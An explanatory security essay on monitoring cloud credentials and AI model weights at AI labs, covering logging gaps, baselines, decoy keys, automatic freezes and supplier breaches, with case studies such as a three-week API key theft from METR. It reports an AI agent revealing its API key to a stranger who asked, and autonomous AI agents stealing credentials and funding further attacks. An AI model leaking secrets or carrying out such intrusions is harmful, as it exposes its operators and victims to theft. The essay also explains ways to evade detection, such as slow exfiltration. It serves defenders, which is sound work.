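CloudTrail, AWS's audit log service, sorts events into four types. It logs only management events by default, according to AWS's *CloudTrail concepts*.

| Type of event | Example | Logged by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Someone creates an access key or edits a policy | Yes |
| Data | A job reads a file of weights | No |
| Network activity | A request passes through a private connection to an AWS service | No |
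| Insights | The rate of some kind of request suddenly jumps | No |

A lab that keeps the default settings will have a record if an intruder edits the policy on its weights store, but not if the intruder reads the weights. If the lab has encrypted the weights with its own key, the requests to decrypt them may be the only trace of the read. AWS charges extra to log data events, which include these reads, and its *Logging data events* notes that they often come in high volumes, which probably explains why AWS doesn't log them by default. But customers can filter them, so a lab can log every read of its weights and training code and skip the far more numerous reads of ordinary files.

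Logs of calls to AI models have a similar gap. On Bedrock, AWS's service for renting models, the ordinary log records which identity called a model but not the prompt or the response. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes a separate setting that stores both. It is off by default and covers one region (a group of data centres) at a time, so a thief can move to a region where the customer never switched it on. The security company Permiso investigated several thefts of AWS keys in 2024 and found that none of the victims had turned the setting on, so they could not tell what the thieves had used the models for (Krebs on Security, 2024).

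Thieves also check whether this logging is on. The intruder in Brucato and Clark's case called models only after confirming that it was off, and Permiso found that some resellers' software makes the same check before using a stolen key. Turning logging on therefore deters some thieves and records what others do. The stored questions and answers may contain customers' data, though, so the lab has to protect them as carefully as the data itself.

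CloudTrail logs also arrive late. According to an AWS statement quoted on its question-and-answer site, AWS re:Post, they arrive about five minutes after a request on average. AWS does not guarantee that time, and customers cannot shorten it. Tracebit, which sells decoys for cloud accounts, measured the delay and found AWS's figure accurate. AWS can also send events directly to its monitoring service, which may be faster than waiting for the log files.

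An intruder who becomes an administrator may try to delete the log. The lab should keep a copy in a separate account that its ordinary administrators can't access, in storage that blocks changes and deletions until a set date. AWS can deliver CloudTrail events to log stores it describes as immutable. By default, AWS shows customers only the past 90 days of account activity, so a lab must keep its own records to investigate older thefts. Bedrock can send its log of prompts and responses only to a store in the same account and region, so the lab has to copy that log to the separate account.

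### Rules and baselines

Fixed rules can catch actions that are suspicious no matter who takes them. For example, Detection.FYI's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* raises an alarm when anyone turns off or changes the logging of model calls. It comes with a list of likely false alarms, such as an administrator moving the log to a new place. A lab can remove most of these by checking each alarm against its list of planned changes. Sysdig, the security company where Brucato and Clark work, has similar rules for a new access key, a newly attached administrator policy and replaced program code, and for sequences such as one identity listing every resource it can find.

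Most actions are suspicious only when the wrong identity takes them. Software can catch some of this misuse by comparing activity with a baseline, a record of which actions each identity normally takes, on which files, from which network addresses, and how often. Suppose an evaluation job reads an average of 400 pieces of a model's weights a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the daily figure varies) of 50. A common alarm threshold is three standard deviations above the average, which here is 550 pieces. If the daily figures follow a bell curve, the alarm will go off on about 0.1% of days without misuse.

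A patient thief can stay below that line. If the model consists of 10,000 pieces and the thief takes 30 extra a day, the daily count will rarely pass 550, and the thief will have the whole model in 11 months. A running total does better, because the thief's excess grows in proportion to the number of days, *n*, while the ordinary variation in the total grows only with its square root. The total crosses the same three-deviation line when

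30 × *n* > 3 × 50 × √*n*

which happens after about 25 days. By then the thief has around 750 pieces, or 7.5% of the model, which is too little to run it. This works only if the software compares each day with a fixed baseline. If it keeps updating the baseline with recent days, it will gradually accept the theft as normal.

Attackers have other ways around baselines. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes one who continuously created and deleted service accounts, none of which would have existed long enough to have a baseline. The intruder in the eight-minute case spread the work over 19 identities and used a tool that changed the network address with every request. So the software has to combine the activity of all the identities that one credential has created or taken on. It can also check whether the program that created a new service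 account normally creates accounts.

### A thousand alarms a day

Even accurate alarms can be useless if real thefts are rare enough. Take an invented lab whose cloud records a million events a day, with alarm software that wrongly flags 0.1% of them, and suppose that one real theft happens each month. The software raises

1,000,000 × 0.1% = 1,000 false alarms a day

or 30,000 a month. Even if it also catches the theft, only one alarm in 30,001 is real. At five minutes each, the alarms would take 83 hours a day, which is more than ten people's full-time work, weekends included. After a few weeks of harmless alarms those people would probably be closing them without reading them.

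Better statistics alone won't solve this, because for half the alarms to be real, the software could wrongly flag only one event in 30 million. Changing what sets off an alarm is easier. All the figures in the table are invented, including the assumption that each of the narrower alarms catches half of all thefts.

| What sets off the alarm | Assumption | False alarms a month | Share that are real |
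|---|---|---|---|
| Any unusual event | 1 million events a day, 0.1% wrongly flagged | 30,000 | 1 in 30,001 |
| An unusual event on the weights | 2,000 events a day, 0.1% wrongly flagged | 60 | 1 in 121 |
| A key reaching its spending limit | 480 keys, each reaching it honestly once in two years | 20 | 1 in 41 |
| Any use of a decoy key | One accident a month | 1 | 1 in 3 |

Narrow permissions make the second row possible. If 2,000 identities can read the weights, the lab has to watch all of them, and most have no settled pattern of use. If only 15 can, there are fewer events and each identity's behaviour is easier to predict. Refusals also become more informative, because a training job that is allowed to do only what it needs will seldom be refused. A burst of refusals therefore suggests that somebody else is trying out its key. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026)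 reports that agents attacked a university's server for more than six hours this autumn and tried more than 30,000 login combinations without success. That many failures would be hard to miss for anyone counting them.

A spending limit caps the loss while somebody investigates an alarm, whether or not the alarm is right. The limit has to be low to help much, since a limit of $10,000 a day would still let a thief spend $210,000 in three weeks if nobody read the alerts.

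Together the last three alarms produce about 81 false alarms a month, or fewer than three a day, which one person can investigate properly. If each alarm misses thefts independently of the others, they catch seven thefts in eight. But in practice their misses will be related, because a researcher who copies the weights at the usual rate, from the usual address, without looking for other keys, sets off none of them.

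### Decoy keys

A decoy is a credential that looks real but gives access to nothing, and no person or program has any reason to use it. A lab can leave one in an old notebook, in the settings of a build machine or among the passwords in a secrets store, and raise an alarm when anybody tries it. It can do the same with a role whose name suggests broad permissions, or with a file that looks like a model. The lab needs a list of its decoys, since otherwise its own secret scanners will report them and an engineer will delete them.

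Thieves do try to use planted credentials. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (2026), the security blogger hrbrmstr, who ran a set of decoy servers, reported that six machines stole 53 planted AWS keys over six days and tried to use them on Bedrock's cheapest model within ten seconds of each theft. AWS runs a worldwide network of decoys called MadPot. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) reported that the median time before someone attacked a new decoy with an exploit for AI software fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026, and that the fastest attack came after 87 seconds.

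An attacker in MadPot, AWS's network of decoy systems, found a tool that hands out cloud credentials, took a set and tested them within ten seconds. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* reports that the attacker then took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes. It listed the account's data stores and users, requested a key to Bedrock and tried five ways of getting the fake data out. AWS thinks, with moderate confidence, that this was an AI agent working alone, because a person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools and a fixed script could not have used them.

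Decoys on the open internet mainly reveal attackers who target everyone. A decoy inside a lab's own systems is more useful to the lab, because anyone who uses it has already got in. But it catches only thieves who look for more credentials, so it may miss someone content with a single stolen key, as the thief who used METR's key for three weeks seems to have been.

### Three weeks at METR

The METR researcher whose key the thief took had no access to sensitive data or models. The researcher was running AI agents on a personally rented AWS server, behind a public web page protected by a Google login. AI had written much of the page's code, which had a "fail-open" flaw, meaning that when the login check broke, the page let everyone in. The page gave no warning, and the server was open to anyone for several days.

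METR suspects that the attacker was looking through lists of newly registered websites for hastily built ones with names that suggested AI agents. The attacker then asked one of the agents for its API key, and the agent revealed it. The attacker also added an SSH key to the server to get back in later. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the stolen API key to run public models, consuming about $600,000 worth of credits that the models' developer had given METR for free.

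METR gives three reasons for not noticing:

- Its staff were used to heavy use and to strange errors. Large tests of unreleased models often produce messages about exceeding a rate limit, many of them spurious.
- Its internal dashboard did not show all users the data on requests that the provider had turned away for exceeding the limit.
- Nobody was paying for the credits, so there was no bill to question, and at the time METR could not put a spending limit on a key of this kind.

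A secret scan of METR's code would not have helped, since the key was on a machine outside METR's systems. A baseline for the whole organisation wouldn't have helped much either, because METR's own experiments hid the theft of nearly $29,000 a day. The same spending would have stood out at once at the small Mexican developer described in Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026), which normally spent very little on AI. At METR, a baseline for each key or each researcher would probably have shown that one person's agents were suddenly using far more than before. A lab that gives every experiment its own key can also find out whose experiment has cost $29,000 today, which is impossible if they all share one.

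After METR established that no evaluation explained the increase, it quickly traced the use to the researcher's server, revoked all of the researcher's access, stopped the server and copied its disk as evidence. It also replaced every credential on the server, copied and then wiped the researcher's laptop, and told the AI company concerned. METR and its security consultants, Calif, each investigated and found no compromise beyond the one key.

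METR then clarified its rules about putting its credentials on machines it doesn't own, introduced a security review for any researcher who wants to publish an application, added spending alerts to keys "where possible", and worked to get rid of noisy alarms. It has since set up monitoring for unusual use of API keys, extended its logs, shortened the lives of its credentials and hired a security lead. These changes match the causes well, especially the reduction in noise, which dealt with the first reason on METR's list. However, somebody still has to read the alerts, and they may not cover every key.

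METR fared better in a second attack, in May, because somebody warned it. Attackers were probing its public systems with the help of AI agents, trying stolen passwords and trying to trick its staff. METR turned off nearly all of its public services, and internal access to sensitive data, while it worked out what was happening. An outside researcher found a flaw in a public page that could have exposed some sensitive test results. The attackers had tried that page in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw. METR had taken the page down early in the attack and put it back a few days later without noticing the flaw.

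### Eight minutes to administrator

The intrusion that Brucato and Clark investigated took place on November 28, 2025. It began with working test credentials that the victim had left in public data stores, whose names suggested AI projects. The credentials belonged to a user who could read much of the account and edit functions on AWS Lambda. The intruder:

1. listed what the account contained across about ten services, including the ones that hold secrets and encryption keys;
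2. tried to take on roles with names such as "sysadmin", and failed;
3. replaced the code of an existing function three times, and extended its time limit from 3 to 30 seconds to give the new code time to finish;
4. used that function, which ran with an administrator's permissions, to create new access keys for an administrator, and read the keys in the function's output.

All this took eight minutes. The intruder then took over several other identities, created an administrator account called "backdoor-admin", read secrets and logs, and ran nine kinds of AI model. The intruder also rented a machine with eight AI chips at $32.77 an hour and shut it down after five minutes. Brucato and Clark think a language model wrote the code and made some of the decisions. Their evidence is good but indirect, and includes attempts to enter accounts with invented numbers such as 123456789012 and a script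 that tried to fetch Anthropic training code from an address that doesn't exist.

With a log that takes five minutes to arrive, a person would have had almost no chance of stopping this intrusion. If the intruder began listing resources in the second minute, the alarm would have gone off at about the seventh, leaving one minute to act. A program could have frozen the key in that time, but an engineer would still have been reading the alert. The intruder edited the function after listing resources, so the log entry for the edit would probably have arrived after they had become an administrator.

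The lab's earlier audits matter more here than its alarms. A search for escalation paths would have found the route from the user to the function to the administrator, and Brucato and Clark recommend granting permission to edit only particular functions, and only to people who need it. After becoming an administrator, the intruder also read the account's findings from Access Analyzer, which reports who can reach what. An intruder can use a lab's list of unrepaired weaknesses to plan an attack, so few identities should be able to read it, and an unexpected reader should set off an alarm.

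| | METR | Brucato and Clark's case |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Three weeks of use | Eight minutes to an administrator's rights |
| Behaviour | Ordinary model calls in large numbers, with one key | Many unusual actions, through 19 identities |
| Why people were too late | The alarms that existed were full of noise | The log alone takes about five minutes |
| Most useful defence | A daily look at spending for each key | No escalation path, and an automatic freeze |

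METR's staff had days to look and saw nothing odd, so faster alarms would not have helped. In the other case, the damage came before staff could look, however careful they were. A lab has to prepare for both, and attacks are moving towards the faster kind. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes agents that stole thousands of credentials in under six hours and dealt with technical problems without an operator.

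### The market for stolen model access

Thieves can now sell stolen access to AI models almost as easily as stolen card numbers. A November 2026 report by Google's threat researchers and Mandiant, a Google subsidiary, describes how one group breaks into companies' clouds while another runs "LLM Mixers", services that pool the stolen access and resell it. Some victims' bills reached $1 million before they cut the thieves off, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*.

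Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes one such service, Jet Night, which sold unlimited use for about $60 a month. A comparable legal subscription costs $100 to $250, and Google thinks Jet Night could profit at its price only by using stolen keys. One of its suppliers made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. That is about $125,000 an hour, roughly 100 times the rate at which the thief in the METR case spent credits. Jet Night told its customers about several outages, which probably happened because victims were revoking their keys.

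LB.ua's *FT* (2026) reports that sellers offer discounts of up to 97% on access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and that some promise free replacement credentials if the first account stops working. Revoking a key therefore ends one victim's losses but does little to the seller. Demand is also rising. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* cites Google's finding that average prices for AI accounts on criminal forums more than doubled in 2026.

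In one of Google's cases, a group of thieves collected keys from public code on GitHub and tested each with a request too small to set off the victim's alerts. Alarms based on volume will miss these tests. If a key works only from the lab's own network addresses, the test fails, and a failed call from an unfamiliar address is rare enough to justify an alarm. In several incidents, the victim had not been using the provider's AI services, and the thieves turned them on. Google advises treating any unauthorised activation as a critical event. An organisation-wide limit on which models anyone may call, which Brucato and Clark also suggest, would block many such attempts.

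Rate limits are a further protection. Business Standard's *LLMJacking* describes a May 2026 case, investigated by the security company CrowdStrike, in which a thief with a long-lived key sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before a rate limit slowed the thief down. Many of the requests seemed to come from the thief's own customers, since they varied in length and went to several models in several regions. A lab that sells access to models can look for the same pattern in the use of its customers' keys. If a key has served one application for a year and suddenly carries hundreds of unrelated conversations, someone else is probably using it.

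Amazon found thieves using stolen API keys to pay for stealing more. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a campaign from October 3 to November 5, 2026, in which agents built on Artex, a free AI tool for security testing, searched for exposed AI applications. The agents extracted API keys, checked that they worked, graded them by what they could reach and added them to a shared pool that paid for the models running the agents. Amazon discovered the campaign because the agents included their working notes in requests to MadPot's decoys. The notes named hundreds of targets, but Amazon warns that the agents did not necessarily break into all of them.

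### Cutting off a stolen key

The speed of these attacks sets the timetable for a response. A lab could aim for the following, counting from the alarm.

1. *Freeze, within one minute.* Software attaches a denial to the identity or switches off the key. This has to be automatic, at least for the alarms that are most often right.
2. *End live sessions, within five minutes.* Sessions can outlast the key, so the lab denies every one that started before the freeze.
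3. *Find what the key touched, with a first answer within an hour.* The lab searches the log as it searched its policies for escalation paths, starting with the stolen key and following every identity that it took on or created a credential for. Each one that turns up gets steps 1 and 2 as well.
4. *Replace, within a few hours for important work and a day for the rest.* Programs get new credentials, and the lab replaces every secret that the thief could have read.

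Step 3 matters most when the intruder is fast. In Brucato and Clark's case, freezing only the leaked key after nine minutes would not have stopped the intruder, who had an administrator's keys by then. The trace would have led to four existing users with new access keys, "backdoor-admin" and six roles. It should also cover machines, because one of the intruder's scripts would have started a server with a public notebook page that would have kept working after the victim revoked every AWS credential.

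The log shows what the thief read only where the lab had switched on the right events. Elsewhere the lab has to assume the worst:

presumed exposed = (what the log shows the thief read) ∪ (what the thief could have read where nothing was logging)

The effective permissions of each identity determine which models a leaked key could reach. A lab that logs every read of its weights may be able to tell its customers and board that nothing was taken. If it kept the default logging settings, it may have to treat every model the key could reach as stolen.

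Staff should copy a machine's disk and memory before wiping it, because wiping destroys the evidence. METR copied the disk. The lab should also check any service it closed as a precaution before reopening it. METR's flawed page went back online during an attack, and Railway restarted its builds while its attacker still had a copy of Railway's code.

### When automatic revocation stops real work

In November, Amazon advised letting high-confidence alerts trigger the response automatically, with people overseeing the results instead of approving each step, according to Mynavi News. The risk is that the software could block a legitimate job. A training run that loses its credentials overnight may leave thousands of rented chips idle until morning.

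A freeze is worthwhile if the loss it prevents, weighted by the chance that the theft is real, exceeds the cost of a false stop, weighted by the chance that it isn't. That gives a break-even point:

freeze if chance of theft > cost of a false stop ÷ (cost of a false stop + loss prevented)

Suppose an engineer takes half an hour to respond. The figures below are invented, except for the thief's rate of spending on the first key, which is assumed to match that of Jet Night's supplier.

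| Credential | Cost of a false stop | Loss in half an hour | Freeze if the chance of theft is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key for calling public models | $5,000 | $62,500 | 7% |
| Role that can read the weights | $100,000 | $50 million | 0.2% |

In the base-rate table, one decoy alarm in three is real, which justifies a freeze in both cases. A key that reaches its spending limit has only about a 2% chance of being stolen, so the software should slow the key down and check with its owner. An unusual event on the weights has a 0.8% chance of being a theft. That is enough to justify a freeze, but freezing on every such event would interrupt honest jobs 60 times a month. Engineers would soon ask for exemptions, and a thief would then want to use the exempt identities.

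A partial freeze is better for such cases. The software can let the job keep reading what it has always read and deny everything else, especially copying files to new places, creating credentials and editing policies. AWS does something similar when it finds a customer's key in public. It warns the owner and blocks the key from creating accounts or new cloud resources. But a partial freeze covers only the misuses that its designers anticipated. When Permiso deliberately leaked an AWS key in 2024, AWS noticed and restricted the key, but did not block it from using Bedrock. Thieves made more than 75,000 model calls with the key in two days, mostly for a sexual role-playing service, and the bill came to $3,500. AWS added Bedrock to the restrictions after Krebs on Security began asking about the research.

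An attacker can also use automatic revocation against the lab. If strange requests freeze an identity, an attacker who knows this can send them to stop the lab's most important jobs. The lab can limit this by basing freezes on actions that need a valid credential, and by capping how many identities the software may freeze in an hour without a person's confirmation. That cap should not apply to roles that can read the weights, because the loss from one missed theft is too large.

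Freezes also have to be easy to undo, or staff will turn the software off after the first night of mistaken freezes. The owner of an ordinary access key can confirm with a physical security key that the activity was legitimate and restore access within a minute. For a key that can reach the model weights, the lab should also require a second person's approval, since the owner may be the thief. To find out what freezes would break, a lab can run the software for a month in a mode that only records the freezes it would have made, and ask the owners of the affected jobs about each one.

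## What managed services do and what they leave to the lab

A lab has to be able to freeze a stolen key at any hour, but few labs can staff a desk around the clock themselves. Covering one desk takes 168 hours a week, which means five or six people, allowing for holidays and illness. If a lab has cut its false alarms to about three a day and each takes half an hour, those people have an hour and a half of work a day between them. A company that watches 50 customers can share the same staff among them. Labs buy much of the rest of their audit as managed services, which a supplier runs for them, for similar reasons.

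| Kind of service | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools built into a cloud | That cloud's own policies and logs | Lists of who can reach what, unused permissions, draft policies | The lab |
| Independent platforms | Read access to every cloud account that the lab connects | One ranked list of findings, often with a proposed fix | The lab, unless it lets the platform make changes |
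| Outside monitoring teams | Alarms and the logs behind them | A judgement on each alarm, then a phone call or a freeze | The outside team up to the limit in its contract, then the lab |

### Three kinds of service

The tools built into a cloud need no new access, since the provider already evaluates every request. Amazon's Access Analyzer reports who can reach a resource and lists roles, keys and permissions that nobody has used for a period the customer chooses. Google's recommender compares a role's permissions with about 90 days of use and proposes a smaller role, which someone at the lab still has to accept. It also flags service accounts in one project that can act as service accounts in another.

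Microsoft's Entra Permissions Management measured excess permissions on AWS and Google Cloud as well as Azure. Microsoft stopped selling it in April 2025 and retired it that autumn. It pointed customers to another vendor, Delinea, and kept some of the checks in Defender for Cloud, its general cloud security product. A lab that had built its audit on the tool had a few months to find a replacement. A replacement can regenerate the findings because it reads the same policies, but it can't recover why somebody approved an odd permission or who owns it, so the lab should keep that information in its own records.

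Independent vendors sell platforms that cover several clouds, which they call entitlement management, or CIEM. The lab creates a read-only role in each account, and the platform uses it to copy the policies and join them into one graph. The graph can include the paths between clouds that each provider's own tool covers only in part. Platforms also rank their findings by severity, but unless the lab labels its stores, a name like "run7" doesn't show whether a store holds an old test model or next year's flagship. Claims about how much a platform detects usually come from its vendor. A lab can check them with little effort during a trial by planting a few escalation paths in a test account and counting how many the platform finds.

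Vendors sell outside monitoring as managed detection and response. The analysts are awake and practised, but they don't know the lab. An analyst with 50 customers can't know that a researcher is reading weights from a new address because the team moved office on Monday. So the analyst phones somebody, and

time to freeze = time to judge the alarm + time to reach someone who can decide + time to apply the freeze

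Ten minutes, 15 minutes and one minute add up to 26 minutes, more than three times as long as the intruder in Brucato and Clark's case took to become an administrator. The lab can eliminate the 15 minutes by letting the analysts freeze identities without asking, but this makes the analysts' accounts worth stealing. A sensible limit is to let the outside team impose or extend a freeze but never lift one, so that a thief who takes over an analyst's account can cause an outage but can't restore access to the weights.

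### What each service covers in the audit loop

| Step | What a service can do | What stays with the lab |
|---|---|---|
| List the identities | List everything in the accounts it is connected to | Connecting every account, and finding the ones nobody mentioned |
| Compute what each can do | Nearly all of it, for cloud policies | Permissions inside the lab's own software |
| Compare with need | Show what nobody has used | Deciding what the work requires |
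| Withdraw the excess | Draft the change, and sometimes apply it | Finding the owner, testing, restoring |
| Watch how identities use access | Raise alarms and sort them at any hour | Explaining unusual but honest work |
| Test the result | Attack the lab from outside | Choosing the targets and fixing what fails |

Managed services are strongest at the second step, which is mostly computation, and weakest at the third. A platform can show that the build job no longer reads the weights, but only the release team knows whether it will need to read them again.

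Someone must also own the repair. If findings arrive at a steady rate,

open findings = new findings per day × average days to fix one

If a lab gets 40 new findings a day and takes 30 days to fix each, 1,200 are open at any time. If it buys a better scanner that reports 80 a day and still takes 30 days to fix each, 2,400 will be open. The extra findings are real faults that existed before, so the purchase hasn't made the lab less safe, but it hasn't made it much safer either. Letting the platform apply fixes itself shortens the list but brings back the risk of breaking a job that runs once a quarter, so it suits fixes that are easy to reverse, such as disabling a key that nobody has used for a year.

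A managed platform has no data on permissions inside the lab's own software, such as which staff can use the internal chat site. The lab can have each application export a list of its users and their permissions, then add the list to the graph.

The messiest gap is computing rented outside the large clouds. Labs rent chips wherever they can get them, and a smaller provider may offer little more than a shared web login, SSH keys on the machines and limited logs. The auditing platform may have no way to connect to it. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes an attack on Fireworks AI, which runs and trains open models for other companies. On October 23, 2026, criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and a day later they used that provider to reach the machines and run their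 own program. They got customers' data. A careful audit of Fireworks' main cloud would have missed the route. Because a lab pays for every machine it rents, comparing the finance department's invoices with the audit's list of accounts each month would find most of the machines that teams ordered without telling the security staff.

### How an auditor's access becomes a risk

An auditing service needs broad read access, but "read-only" permissions differ in what they expose. AWS offers a ready-made policy for security audits that lets a service read settings and policies, and another, ReadOnlyAccess, that also lets it read the contents of stored files. A lab that attaches ReadOnlyAccess lets the supplier read its weights unless a separate encryption key protects them. Some platforms also copy the disks of running machines to search them for flaws and secrets. A disk on a machine that serves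 a model may hold the weights, so the lab should exclude those machines and scan them with its own software.

A platform with many customers raises another problem, which security engineers call the confused deputy. It works like this:

1. The lab creates a role for the platform and gives the platform the role's name.
2. The platform takes on that role from its own account whenever it scans.
3. A stranger opens an account with the same platform and enters the lab's role name as if it were theirs.
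4. The platform is entitled to take on the role, so it scans the lab and shows the stranger the results.

AWS's remedy is an external ID, a unique number that the platform assigns to each customer and sends with every request. The lab's trust policy accepts only requests with the lab's number, so it rejects the stranger's scan, which carries a different one. The protection disappears if customers can choose their own numbers, so the lab should check that the platform prevents this, as well as checking its own trust policy.

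Even a vendor that can't read the lab's files holds a list of the lab's unfixed weaknesses, alongside similar lists for its other customers. If the vendor allows it, the lab can run the scanning software inside its own account and send out only totals, or nothing. The software itself could still be compromised, as the scanner Trivy was, so it should run without unrestricted internet access.

### Breaches at companies that held other people's keys

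Many suppliers hold more than a view of their customers' settings. They hold working keys, because they call other services on the customers' behalf.

Vercel (2026) traces its April breach to Context.ai, a small AI tool that one of its employees used. The route ran through four organisations' worth of trust:

1. Malware that steals saved credentials infected Context.ai, according to Trend Micro.
2. The attacker used the tool's compromised OAuth application to take over the employee's Google Workspace account at Vercel.
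3. That account led to the employee's account on Vercel's own platform, and from there into an internal environment.
4. The attacker listed and decrypted customers' environment variables.

Only variables that customers had not marked as "sensitive" were readable, since Vercel stores the marked ones so that nobody can read them back. A customer's safety therefore depended on a setting it might never have noticed, and Vercel has since promised stronger defaults. Vercel first warned a limited group of customers, then widened its search of the logs and found a small number of other victims. Customers whom a supplier hasn't warned may therefore still be affected, and replacing the keys is better than waiting for the final list. Vercel closed the incident on October 16, 180 days after its first bulletin.

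Vercel published the OAuth application's identifier and thought the application might have affected hundreds of users at many organisations. A lab with an up-to-date list of its connected applications could have checked for it in minutes.

Braintrust, whose platform tests and monitors AI applications, stores its customers' keys to AI providers so that it can call models for them. Someone broke into one of its AWS accounts. The company learned of the breach on May 4, 2026, after a report of suspicious behaviour, and emailed customers the next day (SecurityWeek, *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*). One customer was affected, and three more reported spikes in their AI use. Braintrust locked the account and replaced its own internal credentials (Paganini, 2026, *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks*). It could not cancel the customers'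 keys because other companies had issued them, so each customer had to cancel its own. Customers that used the same key in their live products had to either accept an outage or leave the exposed key active.

Fireworks found on October 6 that an attacker was using its internal credentials. Three of its customers have since traced incidents of their own to the attack.

| Customer | What the customer had shared with Fireworks | What the attacker got |
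|---|---|---|
| Uber | A cloud store built for Fireworks' work | Driving licence details of at least 16,236 drivers |
| Cursor, which makes a coding tool | A read-only store of recorded coding sessions | The sessions, some of which contained credentials, and then much more |
| Notion, which makes workplace software | Text for AI models to sort or answer | Transcripts of customers' AI chats |

Uber had done several things right. Its store existed only for this supplier, and the stolen credentials opened nothing else at Uber, as ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach* reports from a filing by the company's lawyers. Its alarms were on but didn't go off, because the credentials were valid and the traffic followed a route Uber had approved. Fireworks noticed the intrusion on October 6, the attacker took Uber's data on October 7, and Fireworks told Uber on October 9.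 If Fireworks had suspended every customer's connection on the day it noticed, it might have prevented the theft.

An attacker with a read-only key that Cursor had given Fireworks was able to change software on other people's machines, as Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension Incident* describes. Most of the sessions in the store dated from 2025, and a few contained credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used these to get into some of Cursor's other tools and found old code there, along with credentials that users had sent to Cursor's support staff. On October 29, the attacker used a stolen internal credential to put a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users. Once the attacker had the files, Cursor could not have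 stopped this by cancelling the key without also cancelling every credential in the files.

Fireworks was one of many AI platforms to report an incident. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) cites a count by Wiz of at least 14 AI development platforms that did so between October and early November. Wiz found no common flaw and not enough evidence to blame a single group. In many cases, including Vercel and Railway, the attackers targeted stored environment variables. Northflank, a hosting company, told customers to assume that all their environment variables had leaked, and Zeabur, another hosting company, said it would shut down. A lab that depends on such a platform should know how it would run without it.

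### Limiting a supplier and auditing it in turn

The easiest way for a lab to limit the damage from a breach at a supplier is to give the supplier less data. When an attacker broke into Mixpanel, a web analytics company, in November 2025, the stolen records about users of OpenAI's API included names, email addresses and rough locations, which could help someone write convincing fake emails. OpenAI said that the breach exposed no passwords, keys or chats, so its customers did not need to replace their keys. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and planned stricter security requirements for all its partners, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI suffers a data leak after third-party analytics vendor Mixpanel was compromised*.

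*Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) advises companies to limit what each key they give a vendor can do, restrict the networks the key works from, send as little data as possible and practise cutting off the vendor's access. This advice is sound, but while the network restriction stops a thief who tries to use the key elsewhere, it may not stop one working from inside the vendor's own systems, as the wording of Uber's filing suggests its attacker did.

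Cursor's case suggests that a lab should scan files for secrets before sharing them with a supplier, and set an expiry date on the supplier's copy. The lab can also hide a decoy key in the shared files. The supplier's software would process the files without trying the key, so any attempt to use it is suspicious. If the supplier normally reads each file once, a second reading of old files is suspicious too.

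Speed matters in different ways for keys and data. Wiz followed two companies whose keys leaked through one of the October breaches:

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| First use by a thief | Within 30 minutes, one call | Within 30 minutes, one call |
| Heavy use began | Fourth day | Seventh day |
| Size of the heavy use | About 800,000 calls in 30 hours | About 1.7 million calls in 13 hours |

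A warning within three days would have let both companies cancel their keys before nearly all of the loss, which Wiz put at more than $100,000 at list prices. It would not have helped Uber, whose data the attacker took in a day. A contract that requires notice within 72 hours is therefore useful with a supplier that only calls models, but if the supplier holds training data, the lab needs its own alarms and its own way to cut off access.

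The first calls in both cases came from a home internet address that was testing several organisations' keys at once. No single victim could have noticed this, but the company that receives the calls can. A lab that sells access to its models is therefore well placed to warn its customers, and their suppliers, when one address tries many unrelated keys.

Auditing the supplier then means putting it through the same loop as the lab's own staff:

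1. List every identity, key and OAuth application that belongs to a supplier, with the name of someone at the lab who answers for it.
2. Compute what each can reach, counting any credentials inside the files it can read.
3. Compare that with what the supplier has used, and withdraw the rest.
4. Ask who at the supplier can use the access, how long its credentials last, and which other companies host its machines. Fireworks' second breach came through the last of these.
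5. Switch the supplier off for an hour, twice a year, and see what breaks.

The last step also shows how fast the lab could do it in a real incident. Notion learned of the Fireworks incident on November 2, disconnected its systems and deleted its data there, four days before Fireworks told it that somebody might have reached customer data. Notion was right to act before it got that warning. A lab in the same position should save a list of the files before deleting them, because it will later need to know what the attacker could have copied.

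A supplier's repairs after a breach are also worth checking. Fireworks has replaced credentials and service accounts, removed unneeded high-level permissions, made it harder to create new credentials and improved its logs, according to Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers' personal information*. These are the steps of an ordinary permissions audit, and a customer could have asked about each before the breach.

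### When to buy and when to build

RAND's 2024 report favours standard infrastructure from established providers at security levels SL1 and SL2. From SL3, it calls for more in-house work and rules out third-party services that have access to the model weights.

A lab of 30 people that writes its own login system will probably build a less secure one than Amazon or Google, whose systems thousands of customers and attackers test every day. Even large companies can fail to secure systems they build themselves, as Microsoft did when it neglected a signing key.

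In its first bulletin about the breach, Fireworks reported no evidence that anybody had reached customers' models. According to ITPro, it later updated the bulletin to say that attackers had reached incomplete weights and datasets belonging to a limited number of customers, possibly through the second break-in. The customers had no control over how much got out, though incomplete weights may be useless to a thief.

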